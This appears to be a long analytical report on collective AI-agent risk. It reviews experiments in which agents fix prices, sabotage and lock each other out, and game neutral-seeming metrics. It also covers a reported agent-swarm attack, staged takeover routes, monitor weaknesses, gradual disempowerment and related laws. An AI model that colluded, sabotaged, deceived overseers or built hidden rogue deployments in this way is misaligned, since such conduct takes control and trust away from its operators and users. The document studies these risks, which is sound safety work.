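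These results support the premise that copies fail together, though they don't measure how strong that tendency is. The agents started with almost identical instructions and histories, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more. The rush for the queue might also have happened with a mixture of models, since any agent that held back would have lost its place.

### Fixing prices

Similar agents may also stop competing. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which cost each of them 10 to buy, and told each to maximise its own profit. In the standard economic model of this situation, the cheapest seller gets all the customers, so sellers undercut one another until the price is close to 10.

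When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude without being told to. In the first round one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After the researchers removed every direct means of communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Anthropic calls both results collusion, but the second is less clearly so. Perfect competition would also produce identical prices, all close to 10, so the case for collusion depends on how far above 10 the prices stayed, which Anthropic doesn't report. In the version with a private channel, the agents' messages show that they meant to keep prices up, whereas the study of German petrol stations could not establish intent.

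Training can make such behaviour more or less likely. Anderson describes a simulated business contest, Vending Bench Arena, in which Claude agents lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

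Anthropic based its most violent experiment on something it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model were each ordered to rewrite the same program in a different language, such as Rust or TypeScript. At first, none knew about the others. Each order was harmless, and an agent working alone could have carried it out.

With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they fought back. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and shut down the others' work. Some disguised their sabotage. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript one, so that the TypeScript agent's defences would not target it.

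The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never reached a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

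The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview agents locked the other agents out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not reliably more cooperative, and that they can use force faster.

Some of the truces raise a different problem, because the agents stopped fighting by deciding among themselves whose orders to follow, and the users might have wanted to make that decision. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers then gave up the task their users had set.

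This is strong evidence that agents with harmless instructions can do harm together. It is also evidence that the outcome depends heavily on the model.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

The agents in that experiment had reason to fight, whereas Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied teams with a shared goal in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They compared these teams to single agents running on the same model, using 12 tasks where unethical choices could improve business results.

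In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy had to write a proposal for a client. Each task was based on a case in which an American regulator had acted against a company. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had allegedly pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a team wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

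An AI grader scored the consultancy proposals against the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. On a scale from 1 to 7, single Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than teams. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and the grader gave refusals full marks. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters who assessed 74 of the proposals also judged the teams' work less ethical, scoring it 0.38 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

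The teams' records suggest two explanations. When a manager agent divided up a task, the agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering whether the whole task was ethical. Agents that saw more of the task did raise concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to approve whatever passed the existing tests. One reviewer had written a fairly balanced news program itself, but then approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

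Teams don't always behave worse than single agents, as the results for other models show. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for OpenAI's models, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly with or without a team and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. The study shows that testing one agent can lead to wrong conclusions about a team, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose tasks that would tempt the agents.

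### What changes as a group grows

Neither of those studies tested more than 16 agents at once. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied groups of between two and a million agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They used a simple exercise called the naming game, in which two agents meet at random and each picks one of two words. If the words match, both gain points, and if not, both lose some. Each agent has a record of its last few meetings but isn't told that it belongs to a group.

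Groups usually settled on one word, but not always the one their members preferred at the start. For some word pairs, meeting other agents strengthened an existing preference. For others, agents with no preference reliably ended up with the same word. In some cases, the group chose the word its members had initially liked less. For example, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

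In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide the result. In a large group these cancel out, and a slight tendency in how agents react to their recent meetings builds up until it determines the outcome. For an infinitely large group, Flint and colleagues describe the process with the equation

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*),

where *x*ₖ is the share of agents with a particular memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* will have memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The first term counts agents whose memory stops being *k*, and the second counts those whose memory becomes *k*. The equation contains no element of chance, so the same starting point always leads to the same result. Real groups reached this certainty at anything from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

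Quadir, who summarised the study for City St George's, University of London, explains that "misalignment" here means a mismatch between what individual agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values. Flint and colleagues simulated the largest groups from stored probabilities instead of running the models each time, although smaller live runs gave closely matching results.

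The researchers measured how a single agent responds to each possible memory, and used these stored probabilities to work out what a large group would do. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise cites several studies that predicted a group's behaviour from its members' individual responses. Testing how an agent responds to other agents may therefore reveal in advance some group failures that testing it in isolation can miss.

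Researchers disagree about how a majority's influence changes with group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500 and found that the influence stayed about the same or increased slightly as groups grew. *Predictability of Collective Behavior* cites experiments in which it weakened. Neither result can safely be extended to the 1,200 agents of July.

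Group size can also change how much agents gain from acting selfishly. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for games in which individual and common interests conflict. In one game, each player can keep 1 unit or contribute it to a fund, which is doubled and shared equally among all players. If everyone contributes, everyone gets 2, and if nobody does, everyone gets 1. But a player's own contribution returns only 0.5 to that player in a group of four, and about 0.03 in a group of 64.

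The researchers then simulated 512 people who each used an AI assistant and tended to copy the choices of those doing better. People could choose the model and whether to ask it for selfish or public-spirited strategies. The table shows how well the group did overall by the end, from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common fund | 65% | 4% |
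| Paying to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Much of this collapse comes from the rules of the games. Players gain less from contributing in a larger group, and people would also be tempted not to contribute. The strategies were also fixed programs that couldn't communicate, so they couldn't have made agreements like those the agents made in July. The study is a better guide to what may happen when millions of people use separate assistants than to what an organised group of agents would do.

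### Simulated towns and mixed groups

Nearly all these experiments used copies of one model at a time. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) also tested a mixture of models. They placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days, with the same laws against theft, violence and arson in every version. Agents could vote on new rules, and they died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. The table combines the study's results with crime figures from Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026).

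| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Many, rising throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |

The GPT-5-mini agents committed little violence but still died out, which shows that good behaviour isn't enough for a group to survive if it can't look after itself. In the mixed town, some agents behaved differently from copies of the same model that lived only with each other. Akkil told the magazine Shaastra that behaviour, whether a hug or a crime, spreads from agent to agent, and the magazine gives this as the reason Claude agents changed in the mixed town. If so, how safely an agent behaves depends partly on the agents around it.

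The evidence for this is thin. Akkil and colleagues report one run for each town, though they say that repeated runs followed similar patterns. They suggest that the agents in the mixed town may have learned restraint, because crime there rose quickly and then levelled off. But Euronews notes that crime levelled off once seven of the ten agents had died, which is a simpler explanation. The town was also unusually lawless. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), agents could report crimes to the police, but nothing happened when they did.

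The authors work for Emergence AI, which, according to Verdict, sells AI agents and systems to manage them. The company argues that agents need stronger safeguards, and it has a commercial interest in results that make unmanaged agents look dangerous. In September it reported eight more simulations, in which agents teamed up to get round safety restrictions (Angelo, 2026, *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*).

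In the AI Village, a long-running project by the research group AI Digest, 27 agents from different developers share a group chat and work eight hours a day on goals such as raising money for charity. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes how readily the agents accept one another's mistakes. During a game, one agent admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the record, but the group still began to doubt the evidence.

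People couldn't always correct such errors. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When humans told them it didn't exist, the agents took this as an attempt to deceive them and recorded it as one in their history of the Village. The Village suggests that mixing models doesn't by itself prevent shared mistakes, though it isn't a controlled experiment.

### How far harmful ideas spread

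In the most reassuring of these studies, the spread of bad behaviour was easy to limit. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to create messages that would persuade an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. They used another AI model to improve the messages over many rounds, keeping those that spread best.

In one test, an agent "infected" with an idea joined five others on a coding project. Harmless ideas, such as a passion for protecting whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash adopted the belief that AI should dominate humans, and some altered files so that the belief would last. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt it.

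In a second test, agents met in pairs and kept only what they had saved in files after each meeting. If an infected agent passes an idea on in a fraction *p* of its meetings, the idea will tend to spread exponentially once each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. For messages that asked for an action, agents that had saved the message among their standing instructions passed it on about 55% of the time, so an average of two meetings each would be enough. Some of these messages got even Haiku 4.5 agents to delete a user's files by presenting the deletion as helpful.

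But a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. Messages the researchers developed specifically to overcome it also failed, and agents that had read the warning often persuaded infected agents to delete the message. Having a task also gave some protection, mostly because distracted agents forgot to pass the message on. In an imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, ordinary messages did not keep spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found no evidence of a very successful outbreak on the real Moltbook, and concluded that the risk is "real but currently limited".

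This is good evidence that developers can protect agents against strange doctrines. The same warning may not have stopped the agents in July, who passed on working logins and techniques that were useful for agents' own tasks, and did so without needing to be persuaded. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) nevertheless treats the July attack as a case of cultural evolution, because later agents adopted goals and methods from what earlier ones had written. Anderson suggests that ideas may have spread weakly in the laboratory partly because it is hard to invent the kind that real agents would pass on.

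### Why the July agents coordinated better

Anthropic's agents couldn't build a decent game in August, yet OpenAI's agents had organised a serious attack in July. The difference is probably due more to the tasks than to any sudden advance. A game works only if all its parts fit together, so one agent's change can ruin another's. An attack is more like the search for software flaws. Hundreds of agents can try different things and most can fail, since one working login helps them all. A login is also easier to check than the quality of a game, which a group can argue about for hours.

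The July agents also had compatible goals, so they had little reason to fight, unlike the three agents with incompatible orders. OpenAI had trained its models to divide up work, and the agents had several days to try out conventions and keep those that caught on.

The comparison is also slightly unfair, because Anthropic judged its groups on the whole result, while people remember the July group for its successes. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the group, and those that did wasted days on a scorer that didn't exist, an error much like the false agreements in the hidden-profile tests and the AI Village. Agents that are poorly coordinated compared with a well-run company can still work together well enough to break into a company.

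No published experiment separates these explanations. To do so, researchers would need to run the same model on both kinds of task, with and without training in teamwork, in groups as large as the one in July. Most live experiments have used fewer than 100 agents and given them artificial problems. They have also relied on copies of one model. This matters less for understanding July, when nearly all the attackers ran on a single model, than for predicting what will happen when agents from many companies meet.

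### Who was in control of the experiments

The experiments give the clearest evidence about who chose the steps and who arranged the cooperation, because researchers could see exactly what they had asked for and what the agents added. They give little evidence about stopping agents. The researchers were watching, owned the computers and had usually decided in advance when a run would end, so none of the tests shows how hard it would be to stop a group that its operator hadn't noticed. The most relevant result is that agents with incompatible orders locked one another out of a shared machine, since the same methods might also lock out a person.

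| | Search for flaws | Incompatible orders | Price fixing | Simulated towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Anthropic | Anthropic, which gave each agent a different one | Anthropic asked for profit; the agents decided to fix prices | Emergence AI assigned roles; the agents set many goals themselves |
| Who chose the steps? | The agents | The agents | The agents | The agents |
| Who arranged the cooperation? | Anthropic provided the forum and asked for peer review; the agents chose their specialities | The agents, when they agreed a truce | The agents, through a private channel or a public price list | The agents, partly through a voting system that Emergence AI had built |
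| Who could stop it, and how soon? | Anthropic, at any time | Anthropic, at any time; runs lasted up to four hours | Anthropic, at any time | Emergence AI, at any time; runs lasted up to 15 days |

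## Two projected routes from organised agents to lasting loss of control

OpenAI regained control of its agents after the July 2026 attack, but two projections describe how people might lose control of AI permanently. In one, a group of agents takes over an AI company from within and uses it to gain wider power. In the other, people hand over one decision after another to AI for sensible reasons, until they can't take them back.

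Both projections combine steps that have happened with steps that might. A step is observed if it has occurred in a real case, extrapolated if something similar but smaller has occurred, and assumed if it has no real-world precedent.

### Seizure from within an AI company

The first route comes from Ajeya Cotra, who studies loss-of-control risks at METR and was one of the three people who investigated the July attack. In an essay from late August 2026, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The remark is easy to misread, and Cotra soon explained it.

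The comparison runs from the typical reward hacking publicly known six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or opened answer files, to a takeover that begins with the AI company itself. Cotra puts the attack past the halfway point because of how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their projects were and how much they deceived. The 50% is therefore a distance between these two points, not a probability. It is a personal impression, which Cotra does not attribute to METR or the other investigators.

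In the accompanying forecast, Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027 leading agents will probably be *able* to set up a lasting rogue deployment that nobody notices. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra adds the condition that companies do not dramatically improve their security. This forecast is narrower than one of a takeover within six months, but such a deployment would go well beyond the small, removable ones that METR thought plausible in early 2026. The new forecast will be difficult to check because a company that finds no rogue deployment may have missed one.

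Such a deployment would not have the budgets that limited the July group. Agents that could start other agents would not need to look for volunteers with little left to lose. Companies train new models every few weeks, and the rogue agents could interfere with each model's training or invite it to join them. Meanwhile, staff would be handing more and more research to AI, including members of the group. The group might eventually control the company's work and the design of its future models. If governments and armed forces had come to rely on those models, the group could then gain military power.

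| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agents meant to work separately form a group with its own aims | Observed | The July message board |
| Agents gain high-level access to their company's computers | Observed | The takeover of part of OpenAI's systems on 19 July |
| They start further agents that no person knows about | Extrapolated | The July agents gained some of the access this might require |
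| They weaken the systems meant to detect them | Extrapolated | Two smaller cases that OpenAI described in October |
| Newer models join the group | Extrapolated | Agents on another model used what the July group had left behind |
| The group controls the company and its future models | Assumed | None |
| The group gains power over governments and armed forces | Assumed | None |

There is some precedent for newer models joining. The agents that used the earlier group's keys on 19 July had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Cotra, citing OpenAI's report, says they also read the old messages and finished a project the first group had failed to complete, by replacing the programs they had to attack with easier versions. But they were trying to pass their own tests, so this shows that a group's work can outlast its members, not that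 newer models would be loyal to the group.

Five of the seven steps have not yet been observed. If each had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. At 80% each, it would have about a 33% chance. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore lead to very different estimates of the danger.

### Whether groups become more ambitious

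The July agents' goal was to pass a test, which is much less ambitious than running a company. Anderson argues that groups will still tend towards ambition because of three processes, called formation, drift and selection.

Groups form when agents that need help look for others. Suppose 990 agents have modest goals and 1% of them get stuck, while 10 agents have ambitious goals and 90% of them get stuck. About 10 modest agents and 9 ambitious ones will then look for others, so ambitious agents will make up nearly half of the group despite being only 1% of the population.

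The July agents sought one another out after getting stuck, but most may have been stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were ambitious. If 20 more agents in the example had broken tasks, the ambitious share of the group would fall below a quarter. Anderson expects the effect to grow as agents become more capable, since only the most ambitious will still need help. That holds only if developers also remove broken tasks, which remain impossible however capable the agent is.

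Drift happens inside a group. If agents occasionally acquire new goals, those with the largest goals have the most reason to win over others, so their goals may spread furthest. Anderson considers this more speculative. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* proposes one way it could happen, in which an agent that thinks of itself as part of a swarm starts to imitate the others, accept their assignments and put the group first. One July agent, pressed to risk its own task, reasoned "We should obey collective", then asked for two more hours on the task before giving in.

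Selection favours groups that survive attempts to remove them, and Anderson expects persistence and ambition to go together. The message board's return after OpenAI erased the first notes is weak evidence for this, because new agents with habits from the same training rebuilt it. Anderson also notes that accounts of the attack will enter the training data of future models. One incident should have little effect, but repeated incidents might reinforce the tendency to form groups.

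As Anderson admits, the July evidence is mixed, and so is the experimental evidence. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems, some learned to cheat, and the cheating suddenly spread to others. So methods that help with the task at hand can spread quickly, but the harmful ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested were easy to contain.

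Anderson credits the core of the argument to Hu and Mallen, who wrote about the indirect risk of takeover from swarms of agents. Mallen had explored a similar danger in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which concerns systems that pursue only what training rewards, such as a high score or continued use. They have no plan to take power, but an ambitious goal might need to arise only once and could then spread through shared memory. Such a goal could arise by chance, because someone sets an especially ambitious task, or because a system notices that seeking rewards makes little sense outside training and reconsiders what to pursue.

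These systems are also easy to satisfy, so an agent that pursues only a good score might help anyone who offers one, including a person or another AI system that seeks power. On this view, a group's modest aims offer little protection, because a few ambitious members could use the rest. This is plausible given how readily the July agents took on one another's projects, but nobody has yet observed a group move from a modest goal to seeking power.

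### What could stop a rogue group

The simplest objection is that people can cut off the computers. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, calls the explanation of agent swarms "relatively mundane", and it is reassuring that ending an agent's run stops the agent, as it did when OpenAI finally acted in July.

This works only if the company knows about the agents and they all depend on computers it controls. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the July agents had built a "self-respawning fleet" on 11 of its machines. The fleet would have survived the deletion of individual programs, but the models directing it still ran at OpenAI. Cotra suggests that a future group of agents could set up freely available models on outside machines and instruct them to help, so it might not need to copy its own model elsewhere.

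Switching agents off also becomes more disruptive as they do more work. A company can end a test with little disruption. But if the same models write its software, guard its systems and work for its government customers, ending every run would stop all of that too. The objection that people could switch the agents off is therefore strong for a small, new deployment but weaker for one that a company has depended on for a year.

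Cotra finds it comforting that the July agents paid so little attention to people. But Cotra thinks that if the research paper the agents relied on had described human checkers instead of an automated scorer, they might have put similar effort into fooling the checkers, since the same models understand people well enough to give relationship advice.

Agents in a group may also work against each other. Copies of Claude with incompatible orders locked one another out of a shared machine. In the DeepMind experiment, some agents tried to counter the cheating, but they lacked the tools to stop the others. Patel also expects that once one copy of a model joins a conspiracy, the other copies probably will too.

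A long-lived rogue group would lose some of that uniformity, since it would contain several generations of models doing different jobs. Quarrels among them could make the group less effective or expose it, but would not by themselves return control to people, who might face two hostile groups instead of one.

Finally, defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face used a freely available model to analyse the attack, and Patel argues that having models from many developers would make it more likely that one of them reports a conspiracy. Cotra replies that freely available models will be far weaker than those inside the leading companies, and expects them to be more useful for research. A freely available model could also serve as an inspector that two rival countries both trust.

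The defenders' own models may also be unreliable, as the investigators found when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. Cotra adds that models make so many careless mistakes that people could easily take a deliberate one for an accident. AI gives defenders a real advantage only if it is nearly as capable as the agents it watches and unlikely to side with them. These requirements currently conflict, because a company's most capable available monitor is often closely related to the agents it needs to monitor.

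### Gradual handover

The second route is gradual and involves no break-in. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but more importantly because these systems can't run without people. If AI takes over most of what people do, the systems no longer need people, and people become less able to steer them.

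Handing decisions to an AI system can become hard to reverse, even if every step is reasonable and the system never resists anyone. Suppose a city's benefits office lets an AI system draft its letters, which saves money, and then lets it recommend decisions, which shortens the queue. After a few years, the staff approve almost every recommendation, and the office stops replacing people who retire. If the council later dislikes the decisions, it has nobody left who can make them, and more claims arrive than new staff could handle.

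**The economy.** Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies therefore need people as both customers and workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but AI may be able to do nearly all mental work. A company that insists on human oversight could lose business to one that doesn't. AI systems are also cheap to copy, and employers pay no minimum wage or payroll tax for them. People may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer alternatives to AI.

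The loss of influence could be hard to see because people might be getting richer. Suppose national income is 100 and workers earn 60 of it. If income rises to 400 while their share falls to 20%, they earn 80. They are a third better off, but they now decide how a fifth of national income is spent instead of three fifths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. In one model they cite, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

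One projected route is through culture. Because ideas have always needed people to spread them, a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and increasingly read much of what circulates would weaken that limit. They could also produce persuasive ideas faster than societies learn to resist them. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now make models from other companies behave the same way.

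Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so they have reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. Governments funded by oil don't need their citizens' taxes and tend to listen to their citizens less. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing and administration would need its citizens even less. It could also become better at preventing protests.

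Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can influence one another in ways that work against people, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape both laws and opinion for decades. We therefore may not be able to rely on the systems to correct one another, for example on governments to restrain companies. A remedy may also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still afford to live, but they then rely on a state that no longer needs them.

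Gradual loss of control could occur even if no AI system had unusual goals and each did exactly what its users asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies it as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations delegate decisions to AI because it is faster or cheaper | Observed | Pricing software and AI agents already do such work |
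| AI replaces most human labour | Extrapolated | So far machines have automated particular tasks |
| Economies, cultures and states need people less and serve them worse | Extrapolated | States that live on oil revenue |
| Each system's decline makes the others worse | Extrapolated | Companies' influence on laws and opinion |
| People can no longer reverse the process | Assumed | None; every past society has needed people |
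| People lose the means to survive | Assumed | None on a global scale |

The first step is likely to go much further. Anthropic expects some institutions to become mixtures of people and AI, and others to consist only of agents where agents are faster or cheaper. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes agents from different owners that negotiate prices, make bookings and decide which job applications reach a shortlist, mostly without a person seeing the exchange. Researchers at Google DeepMind have warned that an economy of such agents is on course to emerge "by accident".

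Any estimate of how likely the later steps are is a matter of judgement. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand over control to highly capable AI in a way that led to human extinction. Critch placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. Others who accept the same mechanisms could reasonably give a far lower figure, since no society in history has stopped needing people.

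### Whether people would resist

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the most developed criticism of such scenarios, saying that they show society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". The scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using profits to win looser rules, but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as people who lose their jobs or influence forming movements, striking, voting and sometimes fighting. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

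The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and intervene, and they believe intervention is still possible, but they say little about who would oppose whom. Their best reply is that a country that holds back may fall behind those that go ahead, until the most powerful economies are the ones whose people have the least influence. They also argue that the more a restriction costs, the harder companies will try to get round it.

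Much of the disagreement is about timing. A strike works because an employer needs its workers, and a mass protest can work because soldiers may refuse to fire. People will have these means of resistance for as long as institutions need their labour and cooperation, but the harm is least visible during that period. Jedlička's opposition could change the course of events if it came early, but it would have much less force after most work had moved to AI.

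Jedlička also suggests that expecting powerful AI could itself cause a severe social break, which Jedlička calls a social singularity. If that happens, resistance would make gradual handover less likely but might lead to conflict instead.

Institutions have adapted to sudden shocks. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and began to make costly changes. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* acknowledges this but raises the concern that OpenAI's basic approach is still wrong. It also describes the agents' choice of another company as a fortunate one, since otherwise the public might never have learned of OpenAI's failures. Gradual handover provides no such warning, because it has no victim to discover an intrusion.

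There are some signs that people can act before a disaster. In July 2026, senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a statement, which Clark reprints, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It also says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories are thus also carrying out the handover, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect of companies under competitive pressure.

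Another objection is that people could own the AI systems and live on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost influence to entrepreneurs. The example suggests that wealth doesn't guarantee lasting power when the economy changes quickly. It is less convincing as evidence of catastrophe, since most aristocrats lived comfortably afterwards and the people who replaced them were human.

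AI could also help people keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent a person's interests and can keep up with fast negotiations. Such delegates might help people who couldn't otherwise take part, but would also make those people dependent on them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing gradual disempowerment.

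### Coordination or dependence

Seizure needs coordination among AI systems from the start. A single agent could begin a rogue deployment, but the agents it launched would have to divide the work, keep to a common aim and bring in newer models. The later steps also require institutions to depend on AI. A group that controls an AI company gains military power only if armed forces rely on the company's models, and a company can easily switch off agents it doesn't need.

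People could gradually hand over control to AI systems just by becoming dependent on them, even if the systems had no contact with one another. The systems may also adjust to one another, as the trading programs did in 2010, which would speed up the handover. Critch and Stuart Russell, for example, have described a network of automated companies that prefer to deal with one another because it is faster, until the network no longer needs human workers or customers.

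Rivalry between AI systems makes a unified seizure of control harder, but rivalry between the companies and countries that use them drives gradual handover. Making each system obey its users would do a great deal to prevent a seizure, but much less to prevent handover, because in that case the systems are already obedient.

The routes can also combine. Cotra expects a rogue deployment to be hard to find because people will be handing so much legitimate work to AI systems. The early steps of the seizure route have better evidence behind them, but its later steps become plausible only once the world has partly followed the other route.

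| | Seizure from within an AI company | Gradual handover |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The agents, perhaps starting from a task that a person gave them | Nobody chose the outcome; people and institutions pursued their own goals |
| Who chose the steps? | The agents | People chose to delegate; AI systems then made more and more of the decisions |
| Who arranged the cooperation? | The agents | Nobody needed to; competition pushed institutions in the same direction |
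| Who could stop it, and how soon? | The company, within hours, while it knows about the agents and can manage without them | Governments and institutions acting together, over years and at a growing cost |

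## What the distinction means for laws and safeguards

Most safeguards against misuse are meant to stop or punish a person. An AI company can check who its customers are, train its models to refuse harmful requests and ban accounts that break its rules, and the police can arrest offenders. None of this would have prevented the July attack, because there was no malicious customer to screen out, OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and nobody had intended a crime.

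To prevent loss of control, developers have to work on the system itself. They can change its goals, limit what it can access and keep the ability to stop it. Changing its goals does little against a criminal, since the hackers behind GTG-1002 wanted an agent that faithfully pursued its user's goals.

| Measure | Against misuse | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers' identities | Deters offenders and helps to trace them, unless they use stolen keys | Little use when no customer is at fault |
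| Training models to refuse harmful requests | Blocks open requests, but not a job split into innocent-looking parts | Some use, if an agent also refuses harmful steps it thought of itself |
| Punishment | Deters people | Can't deter an agent, though liability may make its developer more careful |
| Training agents to give up on impossible tasks | Little use | Removes one common reason for breaking the rules |
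| Narrow permissions and sandboxes | Limit what someone can do with a stolen account | Limit how far an agent's mistakes can spread |
| Monitoring, with the power to suspend | Cuts off criminals who rely on a company's servers | Ends an agent's run once someone notices a problem |
| Guarding a model's weights, the numbers that make it up | Prevents theft by criminals | Makes it harder for an agent to copy itself elsewhere |

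The last three measures serve both purposes, so they are a good choice for anyone unsure which risk is greater. But some measures against one risk make the other harder to deal with. Training agents to be more obedient makes them easier to control, but also more useful to people who want to misuse them. The filters that stop commercial models from helping hackers also stopped Hugging Face from using those models to analyse the attack.

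### How the laws word the two risks

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has applied to developers of the largest models since January 2026. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

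- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Helping with weapons is misuse, and evading control is close to what researchers mean by loss of control. Whether the wording on unsupervised cyberattacks applies depends on who chose the steps, not on who set the goal. It could therefore cover both exploit_agent, which criminals built to attack without their involvement, and the July agents, if the harm were large enough. GTG-1002 is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether ten minutes of human review in a four-hour job is "meaningful". The statute also uses "loss of control" in its list of reportable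 incidents but doesn't define it.

New York's RAISE Act has almost the same definitions. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill text, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), adds that a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

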